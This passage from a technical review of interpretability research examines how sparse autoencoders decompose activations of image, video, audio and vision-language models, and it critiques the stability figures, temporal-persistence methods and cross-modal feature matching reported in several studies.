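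Olson and colleagues found more mixed results. They compared classifiers trained on the SAE's features with classifiers trained on the original summary vectors. For DINOv2, using the SAE's features raised accuracy from 58.2% to 61.8% on difficult photographs but lowered it from 75.2% to 66.3% on paintings, cartoons and other artistic versions. For ResNet, an older type of image network, it lowered accuracy on all five test sets. They also looked for features that fire on nearly every class in a wider category, such as whales or woodwind instruments, and found 479 among 491,520 SAE features, compared with 6 among the same number of random directions. This is clear evidence of structure, but in only 0.1% of the features.

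### Instability between runs

Fel and colleagues trained each method four times on the same DINOv2 activations. They matched directions one-to-one between runs and measured stability as the average cosine similarity of the matched pairs.

| Method | Explained variance | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 89.5% | 0.542 |
| JumpReLU | 89.9% | 0.539 |
| L1 | 83.9% | 0.710 |
| Convex NMF | 55.5% | 0.933 |
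| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 89.3% | 0.927 |

Convex NMF is an older method that builds every direction from averages of the data. It is stable but reconstructs poorly. The archetypal SAE keeps that restriction while using an SAE's encoder. It first groups the activations into 32,000 clusters and stores their centres as the rows of a matrix C. The dictionary is then

D = WC + Λ

Here each row of D is a direction. The entries in each row of W are non-negative and add up to one, so each row of WC is a weighted average of cluster centres. With centres at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), for example, a direction could be (0.5, 0.5) but not (1, −1). The relaxed version adds Λ, a small correction that lets directions move slightly outside the set of possible averages.

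The improvement in stability is large, but part of it comes from the method's design. In the published code outline, each direction starts at one of the cluster centres, so runs with the same centres have the same starting point. The learned directions are also closer together, which makes close matches between runs easier to find. The highest similarity between two directions within one dictionary is 0.973, compared with 0.728 for TopK.

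A test with known objects gives better evidence. Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects, drawn from sets of 9 to 20, and trained each method on one DINOv2 activation per collage. For each object, they measured how accurately the best single feature detected its presence. TopK reached 81% accuracy and the relaxed archetypal SAE 94%. Always answering "absent" would be right 56% of the time with 9 objects and 80% with 20, so TopK did worse than its score suggests. The relaxed archetypal SAE's higher score shows that the activations contained enough information to separate the objects better than TopK did.

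TopK's stability on images is also not always low. Nelson and colleagues measured a stability of 0.84 on DINOv2 with 40 of 4,096 features active, instead of about 200 of 2,000. This fits the earlier finding that stability in text SAEs falls as k rises.

### Background patches and scattered features

Neighbouring patches often show the same wall or sky, which could lead an SAE to use too much of its dictionary on background. Suppose 40 of the 49 patches in a typical picture show background and one shows a dog's eye. A small improvement on every background patch lowers the total error 40 times as much as the same improvement on the eye patch. The SAE may therefore learn subtle differences between skies before it learns a feature for eyes.

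However, this is an effect of frequency, not of redundancy. Shuffling the patches among unrelated pictures would leave background at 40 of every 49, so the best dictionary would stay the same. *Beyond Semantics* trained its SAEs on four random patches per picture, which removes much of the repetition but leaves the share of background unchanged. Giving background patches less weight during training would test whether they are the problem. Background patches could raise L0 indirectly if the dictionary had too few features left for objects and had to combine several general ones. They don't raise it directly, since patches near the edge activate fewer features than those in the centre.

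Redundancy between patches could raise L0 more directly through the network's attention layers, which copy information from patch to patch. A feature for a dog may then fire on scattered patches that show grass. Suppose each patch has 10 active features for its own content and 20 for the whole picture. L0 is then 30, and the 49 patches together have 1,470 active features. A code that stored the 20 shared features once would need 510, or about 10 per patch. An ordinary SAE encodes each patch separately, so it has to repeat the shared features in every patch.

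*Beyond Semantics* provides evidence that such features exist. It scores each feature by how much it depends on a patch's surroundings. In CLIP with 16-pixel patches, 7,247 of the 24,576 features had high scores, and these tended to fire diffusely instead of marking one object. Removing the high-scoring features from DINOv2 raised the score of a classifier that labels each part of a picture from 25.3 to 26.1 out of 100. Removing the other features lowered it to 15.5, so those carry most of the information about where things are.

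But context-dependent features may not cause the high L0. They are most prominent on patches with very large activations, and those patches activate fewer features than average (13 versus 30 in CLIP, and 7 versus 29 in DINOv2).

### How much one patch contains

A simpler explanation is that an image patch contains more information than a token. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so identifying one takes at most 15.6 bits. A greyscale patch of 32 by 32 pixels takes about 4,400 bits at the rate Llama 2 reached in the compression test described earlier. Much of this is fine texture and noise that an image model can discard, and GPT-2's activations also include context from earlier tokens. But one patch can still show an ear, a collar, part of a fence and the direction of the light, each of which may need its own features. Properties that vary continuously, such as the angle of an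 edge, may need several.

The higher L0 at the centre of the picture supports this explanation, because the network, the SAE and λ are the same for every patch. This evidence isn't conclusive. An SAE with an L1 penalty also uses more features when activations are larger, and Joseph and colleagues link part of the variation between patches to unusually large activations.

Changing how much of a picture each patch covers would help separate the effects of content and redundancy. Smaller patches contain less, so they should need fewer active features. But they are also closer together in the scene and usually more alike, so they should need more features if redundancy between patches causes the high L0.

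*Beyond Semantics* includes a comparison close to this one. Two versions of CLIP use patches of 14 by 14 pixels, but one takes pictures 224 pixels wide and the other 336, so a patch covers 1/256 of the picture in the first and 1/576 in the second. With about 30 active features and dictionaries of the same size, unexplained variance was 17.6% for the larger patch areas and 11.5% for the smaller ones, and cosine similarity rose from 0.873 to 0.913. The two networks also differ in their training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of patch area, but the result favours content over redundancy as the reason image patches need more features.

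## What happens in video and audio models?

If redundancy between tokens harms dictionary learning, the harm should be greatest in video and audio, where neighbouring tokens are often most alike. An ordinary SAE cannot describe several neighbouring tokens with one function, as the classical codes for film and sound can.

### Features that flicker

Dokme and Vishwanath (2026), in *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs on activations from two networks. DINOv2 processes each frame separately, while VideoMAE was trained on video and mixes information across frames. The clips came from Something-Something v2, in which people push, drop or pour things in front of a mostly still camera, and Kinetics-400, which has 400 kinds of action and more camera movement. Each SAE had 6,144 features, 64 of them active per patch, and was trained on 10,000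 clips with every patch treated as a separate input.

The SAEs had no dead features, and the clips that most activated one feature hardly overlapped with those for another. One DINOv2 feature fired on flat surfaces during many different actions, and another fired on a hand pushing something off a table. The DINOv2 SAE explained only 45% of the variance in the video activations, whereas SAEs trained on DINOv2's activations for photographs explained 90% or more. The studies also differ in dictionary size and training data, so this gap is weak evidence that video is harder to reconstruct than photographs.

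The main problem Dokme and Vishwanath found was that the SAE's features were less stable from frame to frame than DINOv2's raw activations. Lag-1 autocorrelation, the correlation between an activation's value in one frame and its value in the next, averaged 0.277 for the SAE's features and 0.435 for the raw activations. For example, a feature for a hand pushing an object might fire in frame 3, disappear in frame 4 and return in frame 6.

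Dokme and Vishwanath attribute this flicker to the hard selection of the k strongest features. Suppose k is 2, and three features have strengths of 5, 3 and 2.9 in one frame and 5, 2.9 and 3 in the next. The two sets have a cosine similarity of 0.9998. Selection turns them into (5, 3, 0) and (5, 0, 3), and the similarity falls to 0.74, although almost nothing in the scene has changed.

Any hard cut-off lowers the correlation, however, even if features do not compete for places. For a Gaussian signal with a lag-1 correlation of 0.435, recording only whether the signal is above its median lowers the correlation to 0.29. A higher cut-off, which the signal rarely exceeds, lowers it further. A fall from 0.435 to 0.277 is therefore unsurprising for any sparse code. Comparing the encoder's outputs immediately before and after selection would show how much the competition adds to the fall.

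Softer selection did not solve the problem. Dokme and Vishwanath tried rules that reduce weak features gradually instead of cutting them off at a fixed number. At the softest setting, about 20 features were active per patch, but the SAE's reconstruction was worse than always outputting the average activation.

Smoothing the codes after training also failed. The best of three methods, a moving average, raised the correlation only to 0.280, and the accuracy of an action classifier trained on the codes fell from 19.1% to 7.1%. The smoothing test may have a flaw, because in a long series this moving average would give even independent noise a lag-1 correlation of 0.7.

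Research on self-driving cars gives independent evidence that SAEs capture change over time poorly. *Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features* (Tao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied three networks that predict how a traffic scene will develop and choose the car's actions. On the fuller of two training sets, SAEs with 64 active features captured 68% of the variance in activations, but only 44% of the variance in how activations changed from one observation to the next. The two percentages would be equal if the SAE's errors persisted over time as much as the activations do, so the errors must change faster, either because features flicker or because the SAE leaves out details that change quickly.

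### Training features to persist

To reduce the flicker, Dokme and Vishwanath adapted the T-SAE's training method from text to video. They trained the SAE to make a patch's code more similar to the code at the same position in the next frame than to the codes of other patches. Some versions also reserved a fifth of the dictionary for high-level features, as in a Matryoshka SAE. The table gives results for DINOv2 on Something-Something v2, where the classifier had to distinguish 174 kinds of action.

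| Input to the classifier | Explained variance | Lag-1 correlation | Action accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | not applicable | 0.435 | 17.4% |
| Ordinary SAE | 0.454 | 0.277 | 19.1% |
| Temporal SAE | 0.320 | 0.299 | 20.2% |
| Temporal Matryoshka SAE | 0.334 | 0.360 | 20.4% |
| Temporal Matryoshka SAE, tuned for persistence | 0.281 | 0.462 | 20.0% |

A stronger reward makes features more persistent but worsens the reconstruction. The most persistent version has a higher correlation than the raw activations, so it may smooth over real changes in the scene. *EraseSAE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a related penalty in video generators, but applies it only to the features that describe the background, which should change slowly.

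The highest action accuracy was 21.3%, 3.9 points above the raw activations, and came from an SAE also trained to give similar codes to adjacent patches in the same frame. The ordinary SAE scored 1.7 points above the raw activations. All the SAEs gave the classifier eight times as many inputs as the raw activations did, which can raise accuracy even if the features are meaningless. In a further test, an SAE whose decoder kept its random starting directions reached 19.6%, compared with 19.7% for a fully trained one. The accuracy gain is therefore poor evidence that the dictionary contains the right directions.

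The gain also depended on the data and the network. On Kinetics-400, the classifier reached 33.3% accuracy with raw DINOv2 activations, 28.3% with the ordinary SAE and 30.5% with the temporal one. Dokme and Vishwanath suspect that camera movement is the cause, because the same position in the next frame may show a different object. With VideoMAE, SAE features raised accuracy on Something-Something v2 from 29.2% to 32.4%, but rewarding persistence made almost no difference. VideoMAE's training on video may already have made its activations consistent over time.

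The improvement was larger when matching clips to written descriptions of actions. With DINOv2, the clip that matched the description ranked first 4.6% of the time using raw activations and 13.0% using the ordinary SAE's features. When Dokme and Vishwanath used the SAE's reconstruction instead, which has as many dimensions as the raw activations, the figure was only 5.4%. They take this as a sign that sparse decomposition itself helps, but the reconstruction accounts for less than a tenth of the gain, and the rest came from using the much longer sparse code.

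### How much are 16 frames worth?

Redundancy between frames also means that a clip contains fewer independent examples than it has frames. Suppose the activations follow a first-order autoregressive model, in which each value equals ρ times the previous one plus independent noise, measured from the mean. For estimating the mean, n frames are then worth about

n × (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

independent ones. With 16 frames and ρ = 0.435, this gives 6.3. The formula is an approximation for long series, and the exact sum for 16 frames gives 6.75.

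The calculation assumes that the mean and variance stay constant and that the correlation shrinks by the same factor with each step, from 0.435 for adjacent frames to 0.19 and then 0.08. A fixed background would violate the second assumption. If 30% of the variance came from things that differ between clips but stay constant within each one, a clip of any length would be equivalent to at most 3.3 independent frames. Dokme and Vishwanath measured correlations of up to 0.75 between adjacent frames in an early layer. At 0.75, the formula gives 16 frames an effective sample size of 2.3 independent frames.

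Learning a dictionary is also harder than estimating a mean, because the data must contain features in many combinations. The figure of 6.3 is therefore only a rough guide, but it suggests that this effect of redundancy is manageable. By the same formula, 10,000 clips would provide about 63,000 independent examples at each patch position, and researchers can add more clips. When Dokme and Vishwanath doubled the number of clips, action accuracy with the ordinary SAE rose from 19.1% to 21.9%, although the classifier also had more training examples.

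A lag-1 correlation of 0.435 means that a value in one frame predicts only about 19% of the variance of the same value in the next, which is less than we might expect from film. In the text experiments, Lubana and colleagues' network explained 40% of the variance of Gemma's activations on web text from earlier tokens. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because that network could use many earlier tokens, but they don't support the assumption that activations are far more redundant in video than in text.

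### A misleading comparison between networks

Pach and colleagues' monosemanticity score averages the similarity between the inputs on which a feature fires, so it depends on how similarity is measured. Dokme and Vishwanath first measured it using each network's own activations. With that measure, VideoMAE's features scored 0.97 and DINOv2's scored 0.36, which would suggest that a network trained on video has much cleaner features.

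When they measured similarity with CLIP instead, both scores were about 0.68. The original gap must therefore have come largely from how the two networks represent clips in general. If a network gave every pair of clips a similarity of 0.97, every feature would score 0.97, even one that fired at random. Something like this probably happened with VideoMAE, because all six of its SAEs scored between 0.969 and 0.974.

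All 12 SAEs scored between 0.668 and 0.683 under CLIP, but this doesn't prove that their features are equally clean, because CLIP may give two random clips of hands handling objects a similarity nearly as high. Scoring features that fire at random would show whether it does. Without that baseline, the score can help compare SAEs trained on the same network, but a difference between an image model and a video model may reflect only how similarity was measured.

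### State changes in first-person video

*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Egocentric State-Change Features in Frozen V-JEPA Representations* (Tjitrahardja, 2026) studies V-JEPA 2, a video model that learns by predicting its own representations of hidden regions. The study uses 5,000 eight-second clips filmed from the camera wearer's point of view. In half of them, an object changes state, for example in its shape or texture.

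The SAE had 16,384 features, with 32 active per token. It explained 71% of the variance and had no dead features. Bhalla and colleagues' text SAEs had dictionaries of about the same size and explained about 75% with an average of 20 active features. The networks are too different for a precise comparison, but video clearly doesn't always need hundreds of active features per token.

These results also show how much redundancy an ordinary SAE's codes retain. Features fire 262,144 times across each clip's 8,192 tokens. If all features were equally common and the tokens were independent, each feature would fire about 16 times per clip, and nearly all 16,384 would appear. On average, only 1,162 (7.1%) appeared, each firing about 226 times. Some features are more common than others, which partly explains this, but the SAE also seems to reuse features heavily within a clip. During training, the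 number of features per clip fell from 1,591 to 1,162 while the explained variance rose slightly.

Classifiers trained on the SAE's features detected state changes better than those trained on the original activations. Given one clip with a change and one without, they ranked the pair correctly 75.1% of the time, compared with 70.2% for those trained on the activations. The result comes from a single data split. The SAE classifier also had 16 times as many inputs, and Tjitrahardja trained the two classifiers differently.

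Tjitrahardja then examined the ten features whose activity rose most around the moment the change begins. Five had a recognisable pattern in all five clips reviewed, such as a hand changing its grip on an object, and the other five were ambiguous. None of the SAE's features marked the moment precisely, since the correlation between the time of a feature's peak and the time of the change never exceeded 0.15 in absolute value. The features seem to represent particular arrangements of hands and objects more than the event itself.

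### Speech and other sounds

*AudioSAE* (Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues, 2026) trained SAEs on every encoder layer of two audio models, Whisper and HuBERT. Whisper was trained mainly to transcribe speech, and HuBERT to predict labels for hidden stretches of it. The SAEs had 6,144 features, with an average of 50 active per token, and were trained on about 2,800 hours of speech, music and other sounds.

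The researchers report that over 50% of features reappear when the SAE is retrained from a different random seed. They count a feature as reappearing if some feature in the other SAE fires on mostly the same tokens, meaning that both fire on more than half of the tokens on which either fires. The table gives the share of HuBERT features that passed this test on three kinds of recording.

| HuBERT layer | Speech | Music | Other sounds |
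|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 6% | 7% |
| 4 | 29% | 25% | 23% |
| 7 | 48% | 41% | 37% |
| 10 | 70% | 55% | 44% |
| 12 | 51% | 37% | 30% |

The figure of over 50% therefore holds for speech in layers 10 and 12, and for music in layer 10. The comparison between seeds covers only HuBERT. We also can't compare these percentages with the 30% that Paulo and Belrose found for text, because they compared directions instead of firing patterns, required one-to-one matches and used a dictionary about 21 times as large.

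The differences between layers are more informative, because the recordings are equally redundant in every row. Stability on speech still rises from 7% to 70% between layers 1 and 10, and the modality's redundancy can't explain a tenfold difference within one network. The redundancy of the activations may change from layer to layer, but that depends on HuBERT as well as on sound.

Aparin and colleagues also tested whether they could erase one concept without damaging others. They used recordings of five people saying letters of the alphabet and ranked HuBERT's SAE features by how well each distinguished the vowel "A". They then removed features in that order, retraining a classifier after each removal. The classifier could no longer recognise "A" after they removed 1,152 features (19%), but it could still recognise the other vowels until they removed more than 27%. This gap shows that the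 features separate the vowels to some degree.

Aparin and colleagues contrast these numbers with text, where removing tens of features can erase a concept. They attribute the difference partly to greater redundancy in audio. But the number of features that must be removed depends heavily on the classifier. With standard regularisation, which discourages large weights, removing only 160 to 400 features (3 to 6%) had a comparable effect. The unregularised classifier can detect fainter traces of the vowel, but it had more inputs than training examples and was numerically unstable.

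Recognising a vowel takes far fewer features than erasing it. One or two of the best features were enough to tell one vowel from the others, so the SAE represents vowels compactly. Hundreds of other features also contain some information about vowels. A vowel affects many properties of a sound, and some of these features may correctly represent those properties rather than duplicate the vowel feature.

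Other features fired on laughter, whispering, or the beginning and end of speech, but the researchers found no reliable single feature for breathing or animal sounds. Whisper sometimes detects speech in recordings that contain none. Adjusting 100 features reduced these false detections from 37% to 11% of recordings, but raised the word error rate on real speech from 5.1% to 5.5%. An adjustment three times as strong almost eliminated the false detections but raised the word error rate to 98.4%.

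### Compressed audio

Many audio generators first compress sound with an autoencoder and then work with the compressed representations, called latents. In *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders*, Paek, Zang and colleagues (2025) trained L1 SAEs on the latents of several such autoencoders, using the same 31 hours of music. Across the dictionary sizes and penalties they tried, between 0.1% and 0.7% of the features were active at a time for the autoencoder WavTokenizer, and between 5% and 45% for EnCodec. These ranges depend partly on how the latents are scaled, but they show that identical recordings can lead to very different SAE codes.

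Aparin and colleagues also tried EnCodec but dropped it because their SAE had only about as many live features as the latents had dimensions. This is a sign of poor decomposition, whether or not anyone can name the features. It is less clear whether EnCodec or the training was the cause, since Paek and colleagues found that EnCodec's SAE features predicted loudness better than those of the other autoencoders.

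Paek and colleagues tested what the SAE's features represent by training linear classifiers on them to predict measured properties of the sound. Accuracy was 75 to 87% for pitch, divided into 66 levels, but only 17 to 46% for timbre, which they approximated by brightness and divided into 20 levels. The SAE may have lost information about brightness, or the latents may never have contained it in a form a linear classifier could read. Training the same classifiers on the latents would distinguish these explanations.

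### When a feature has no name

Even a clean audio feature can look like a failure if nobody can describe it. A word or image patch often makes sense on its own, but a 20-millisecond token of sound is too short for most listeners to recognise anything. Aparin and colleagues therefore joined a feature's most active moments into two-second chunks, had a captioning model describe them, and used a language model to summarise the captions. A feature that fired on the sound "ba" was labelled "a man is speaking". The mistake was in the label, not the feature, because the captioning model had learned mostly from music and environmental sounds. *AR&D* (2026) also uses captions to name features in audio language models, so its labels also depend on caption quality.

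*Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models* (Singh, Cherep and Maes, 2025) interprets features of MusicGen, a music generator, using tracks about ten seconds long. It keeps only features that fired in 1 to 25% of tracks. One SAE on the larger version of MusicGen had 2,344 such features out of 65,536, while no SAE on the smaller version had more than 59.

These counts understate how many features might be meaningful. In the SAE with a count of 2,344, a feature fires on 0.15% of tokens on average. Ten seconds contain about 500 tokens, so such a feature would appear in about 53% of tracks if its firings were independent, and Singh and colleagues would discard it. Their filter is therefore more likely to keep features that fire repeatedly within a few tracks, such as those for an instrument or a genre. It can exclude a feature for a brief, common sound even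 if the feature fires only on that sound.

The source of the labels also mattered. Singh and colleagues had listeners choose the best label for a feature and rate their confidence in it. Confidence averaged 3.96 out of 5 for labels from specialised music classifiers and 3.19 for labels from Google's Gemini, a general-purpose model. The features were of the same kind in both cases, so a low rating may reflect the labels rather than the dictionary. Some coherent features, such as one for wavering bell-like sounds, had no standard name.

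Researchers can test a feature without naming it by changing it and listening to the result. Strengthening a feature made MusicGen's output more similar to that feature's typical clips for 15 to 35% of the features tested, depending on the SAE. Singh and colleagues then took the 50 features that worked best and asked ten people which of three outputs matched a typical clip. The listeners chose the output made with the strengthened feature 66 times out of 100, and the unchanged output and one altered in a random direction 17 times each. Some features therefore influence the music in a way people can hear, though the listening test covered only the most successful ones.

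Another test is how features relate to each other. Lin and Xia (2026), in *From Isolated feature to Orbits*, trained three SAEs together on the same music, with each SAE's version one semitone higher than the last. The SAEs had to use the same feature numbers for corresponding moments, which encouraged a feature for a C major chord in one SAE to share its number with a feature for C sharp major in the next. Lin and Xia could then compare directions across the SAEs to find each feature's counterpart one semitone higher within a single SAE.

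They followed these links from feature to feature and found rings that returned to their starting point after exactly 12 steps, the number of semitones in an octave. Nothing in the training required the rings to have that length, so this is good evidence that the features represent real musical structure. The method finds the rings without labels, and naming one chord in a ring identifies the other eleven. One ring appeared to represent the fourth note of the current major key, a pattern that researchers had not previously reported in such models.

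## What happens when images and text share one model?

The comparisons so far changed the network along with the modality, for example from GPT-2 to CLIP. Some models handle both images and text, so researchers can train SAEs on both modalities in the same network. These models have two common designs.

In one design, a vision encoder turns a picture into patch vectors, and a small network called a projector converts them into image tokens. These come before the text tokens in the language model's input. An SAE trained on the image tokens therefore receives many neighbouring tokens that are similar.

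The other design, used in CLIP, has one encoder for pictures and one for captions. Training places a picture and its caption close together in a shared embedding space. Each picture or caption gives a single vector, so an SAE trained on these vectors never receives a series of similar neighbouring vectors.

### Image tokens in a language model

In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on three models of the first design. They used their method, MMDiff, to look for features that change when a language model is trained to process images. The most useful comparison here uses LLaVA-MORE, which connects CLIP's image encoder to the language model Llama 3.1 8B.

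The researchers ran 50,000 image-question pairs through LLaVA-MORE. For each layer, they trained three SAEs, each with about 32,000 features, 50 of them active per token. The three SAEs used the same optimiser and training schedule and differed only in the loss mask, which counted image tokens, text tokens or both.

The text-only SAEs quickly reached the lowest error, close to zero, despite having fewer tokens to learn from. The image-only and mixed SAEs levelled off at a higher error. This gap may reflect the SAEs' starting point rather than images being harder to decompose, because all three started from an SAE that other researchers had already trained on Llama's text activations. Batra and colleagues point out that text tokens stay close to the activations this SAE was made for, while the projector's image tokens do not. The image-only dictionaries also moved furthest from their starting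 directions in the early layers, where the mismatch should be greatest.

A fourth SAE started from random values and trained on both kinds of token. Its error was higher than the mixed SAE's, which had the same data and settings, so the starting point still mattered at the end of training. Starting from a text dictionary probably helps most with text. The only SAE trained from scratch mixed the modalities, so we can't tell whether images would still do worse from a random start.

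The two sets of tokens also differed in other ways:

- **Number.** CLIP's encoder cuts each picture into 24 × 24 = 576 patches, while a question has only a few words. The mixed SAE therefore trained mostly on image tokens, which may be why it behaved like the image-only one.
- **Variety.** Short questions about pictures resemble one another more than ordinary text does. This may help explain the near-zero error, since text SAEs in earlier sections often left 15 to 35% of the variance unexplained.
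- **Context.** Llama reads from left to right and the picture comes first, so text tokens can use information from the picture, but image tokens cannot use the question.

The shared starting point also makes the dictionaries look more stable. Batra and colleagues retrained SAEs on another model, PaliGemma 2, with a different random seed. Features with the same index had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 across the two runs. But both runs started from the same text dictionary, and about three quarters of the features kept a similarity of at least 0.88 to their starting directions, which left little room for the runs to differ.

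### Features scattered across patches

Liao, Yang and Wei (2026), in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, trained TopK SAEs on image and text tokens together from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They found that an ordinary feature often covers only part of an object or also fires on unrelated patches. For example, one feature for a park bench also fired on grass.

The alternative, S²AE, first groups patches into regions if they exchange a lot of information through the model's attention layers and lie close together in the picture. Training then adds two penalties, both of which use the square root of how many of a region's patches a feature fires on.

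The first penalty discourages a feature from firing in several regions. It adds up the square roots over all regions and squares the total. The penalty is 2² = 4 for a feature that fires on four patches in one region, and (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)² = 16 for one that fires on a single patch in each of four regions. The second penalty encourages patches in a region to share features by adding up the square roots over all features. For four patches, this penalty is 2 if they share one feature and 4 if each uses a different feature.

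Liao and colleagues measured how well the patches where a feature fires overlap with the best-fitting region, with 1 being perfect overlap. At layer 15, the average rose from 0.516 to 0.594. Across the four layers tested, L0 fell from 256 to between 180 and 215, while explained variance stayed above 99%.

Part of the gain in overlap comes from scoring the SAEs with the same kind of regions the researchers had used in training. They also measured whether patches in the same region activate the same features, which is a more direct test of fragmentation. On this measure, S²AE did worse than the ordinary SAE (0.153 against 0.199). The first penalty alone lowered the score to 0.080, and adding the second recovered only part of the loss.

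The effect on shared concepts was also mixed. Liao and colleagues had language models describe what each feature represents in pictures and in text. At layer 15, the two descriptions agreed for 35% of the features active in both modalities, compared with 32% for the ordinary SAE. But the share of features active in both fell from 68% to 40%. Multiplying these figures shows that features with a consistent meaning in both fell from about 22% to 14% of all describable features. This share also fell at layers 10 and 20 but rose slightly at layer 5.

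Liao and colleagues conclude that clean features are harder to learn for images than for text, because the ordinary SAE at layer 15 scored 0.49 for monosemanticity on images and 0.87 on text. But this gap, like the one between VideoMAE and DINOv2, may reflect only how the scoring model measures similarity.

Fragmentation may not be specific to images either. In the experiments on stories, ordinary SAEs also gave neighbouring text tokens rather different codes.

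### One vector per picture or caption

Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained BatchTopK SAEs on CLIP and three other vision-language models. The data were 600,000 vectors from photographs and their captions. For each feature, the researchers calculated a modality score:

average strength on images / (average strength on images + average strength on captions)

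Each feature has a score from 0 to 1, where 0 means it fires only on captions, 1 means it fires only on images, and 0.5 means it is equally strong on both. Most features scored close to 0 or 1, and these accounted for almost all of the total activation. A photograph of a surfboard and its caption can therefore have similar vectors but activate different features.

One possible reason is the hard cut-off in the SAE's encoder. Suppose photographs of dogs score 0.31 on a dog feature, captions about dogs score 0.29, and the cut-off is 0.30. The feature then fires only on photographs, although the scores are nearly the same. In support of this explanation, Papadimitriou and colleagues found many features that fired almost entirely on one modality but whose directions barely distinguished images from captions.

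Another reason is that the model may represent the same concept by different directions in images and text. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, tested this by training separate SAEs on image and caption vectors. They compared the directions of paired features that tended to fire on matching pictures and captions, with a correlation of at least 0.6. They also compared SAEs trained on the same modality from different random seeds.

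| SAEs compared | Average cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity) |
|---|---|
| Image and image | 0.168 |
| Text and text | 0.170 |
| Image and text | 0.560 |

The distance between modalities is much larger than random variation between runs would explain. Part of it comes from features that SAEs learn unreliably, since the distance fell to about 0.27 when both features were among the most stable 5%. In a check that did not rely on correlations, the average distance between the best image feature and the best text feature for 65 kinds of object labelled by people was 0.511, similar to the result of the full comparison.

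Judging by the two distances within a modality, matched features were about equally reproducible for images and text when each item had one vector. But this comparison covers only features that have a well-correlated partner in the other run, and many may not have one. When Papadimitriou and colleagues compared all 4,096 features of SAEs trained on the model SigLIP2, average stability was only 0.16. It was 0.92 for the 512 most active features, which carried about 99% of the total activation.

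### Why training splits a concept

Suppose the image and text directions for "dog" have a cosine similarity of 0.5, so they are 60 degrees apart. An SAE with two dog features can reconstruct both directions perfectly. If it has only one, the best single direction lies halfway between them and leaves (1 − 0.5)/2 = 25% of each direction's squared length unexplained. When the dictionary has room for both, two features therefore give a lower reconstruction error. Lee and colleagues prove this for features so rare that they almost always occur alone.

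They also tested it on artificial data in which they could set the angle between the two directions. When the directions were identical, a single SAE for both modalities did better than two separate ones. When they were close but not identical, the single SAE often merged them and recovered them less accurately. The data were independent pairs with one vector per modality, so the problem arose without any redundancy between tokens.

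The reason the directions differ is less clear. Lee and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that training aligns common concepts more strongly than rare ones because common concepts contribute more to the similarity between pictures and captions.

An SAE may split a concept because the model does. A dog feature that ignores captions is not clean, but if the model uses two directions for "dog", two features describe the model more accurately than one.

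### Reconnecting the two halves

One remedy is to keep the dictionary unchanged and look for pairs of features that belong together. Papadimitriou and colleagues use a bridge score, which multiplies how strongly two features fire together on matching pictures and captions by how similar their directions are. The score linked an image feature for surfboards to several related caption features.

A different encoder can also help. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) introduced an SAE based on matching pursuit, which picks features one at a time. *Decomposing Multimodal Embedding Spaces with Group-Sparse Autoencoders* (Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli, 2026) notes that this method increases the number of features shared between modalities, although it was designed mainly to find hierarchies. A plausible reason is that once the encoder has subtracted what is typical of photographs,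 the remainder of an image looks more like the remainder of a caption.

Kaushik and colleagues instead change the training objective. Let zᵢ be the strength of feature i on a picture and wᵢ its strength on the caption. Their group-sparse penalty is

Σᵢ √(zᵢ² + wᵢ²)

If the picture and the caption each activate a different feature with strength 1, the penalty is 1 + 1 = 2. If they both activate the same feature with strength 1, the penalty is only √2, or about 1.41. A second version also blocks the same random set of features for both during each training step, so both can only activate the features that remain.

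The researchers tested both versions on CLIP and on CLAP, which places sounds and captions in a shared space. They trained the CLAP SAEs on music and found that ordinary SAEs split features between music and text too. The table shows how often the sparse code of a picture or recording was closest to that of the correct class name.

| Task | Ordinary SAE | Group-sparse | Group-sparse with blocking | Original vectors |
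|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small pictures, 10 classes | 65.7% | 80.8% | 84.2% | 91.6% |
| ImageNet photographs | 30.3% | 35.4% | 37.3% | 68.6% |
| Music genres | 37.6% | 70.5% | 67.2% | 71.0% |
| Musical instruments | 26.5% | 30.3% | 35.4% | 33.9% |

Kaushik and colleagues also prove that any fully split dictionary can be extended so that every picture shares a feature with its caption. But their construction adds one direction for each training pair, so the proof doesn't show that the shared directions would represent concepts.

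Iso-Energy alignment, from Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), also changes the objective, rewarding an SAE when a picture and its caption strongly activate the same features. This uses the redundancy between the two as a training signal, much as the temporal SAEs use redundancy between neighbouring tokens.

Lee and colleagues show that both objectives involve a trade-off. In the example with directions 60 degrees apart, the Iso-Energy reward has no effect below a weight of about 0.67. Above that, it merges the two features into the direction halfway between them, which gives the 25% error calculated earlier. A strong enough group-sparse penalty also merges them, and an even stronger one switches the merged feature off.

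Their own method avoids this trade-off. They train one SAE per modality, then match image features to text features one-to-one to maximise the total correlation on matching pairs. Matching only renumbers the features, so the reconstruction stays the same. They compared the methods on CLIP, using the same total number of SAE parameters for each.

| Method | Reconstruction error | Correct caption ranked first | ImageNet accuracy | Object categories matched |
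|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared SAE | 0.090 | 6.1% | 15.7% | 16 of 65 |
| Shared, Iso-Energy | 0.091 | 4.7% | 13.0% | 18 of 65 |
| Shared, group-sparse | 0.105 | 7.1% | 26.6% | 5 of 65 |
| Separate, then matched | 0.089 | 16.0% | 25.1% | 29 of 65 |

The last column counts the object categories for which a method treated the best image feature and the best text feature as the same. The group-sparse SAE had the highest ImageNet accuracy but matched the fewest categories, so high accuracy doesn't show that individual image and text features correspond.

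Even the best method matched fewer than half of the categories. Some concepts may have no one-to-one match, for example if one image feature corresponds to a combination of text features. When Lee and colleagues allowed such combinations in a separate comparison, the correct caption ranked first for 25.5% of pictures, up from 18.7%.

### The missing experiment

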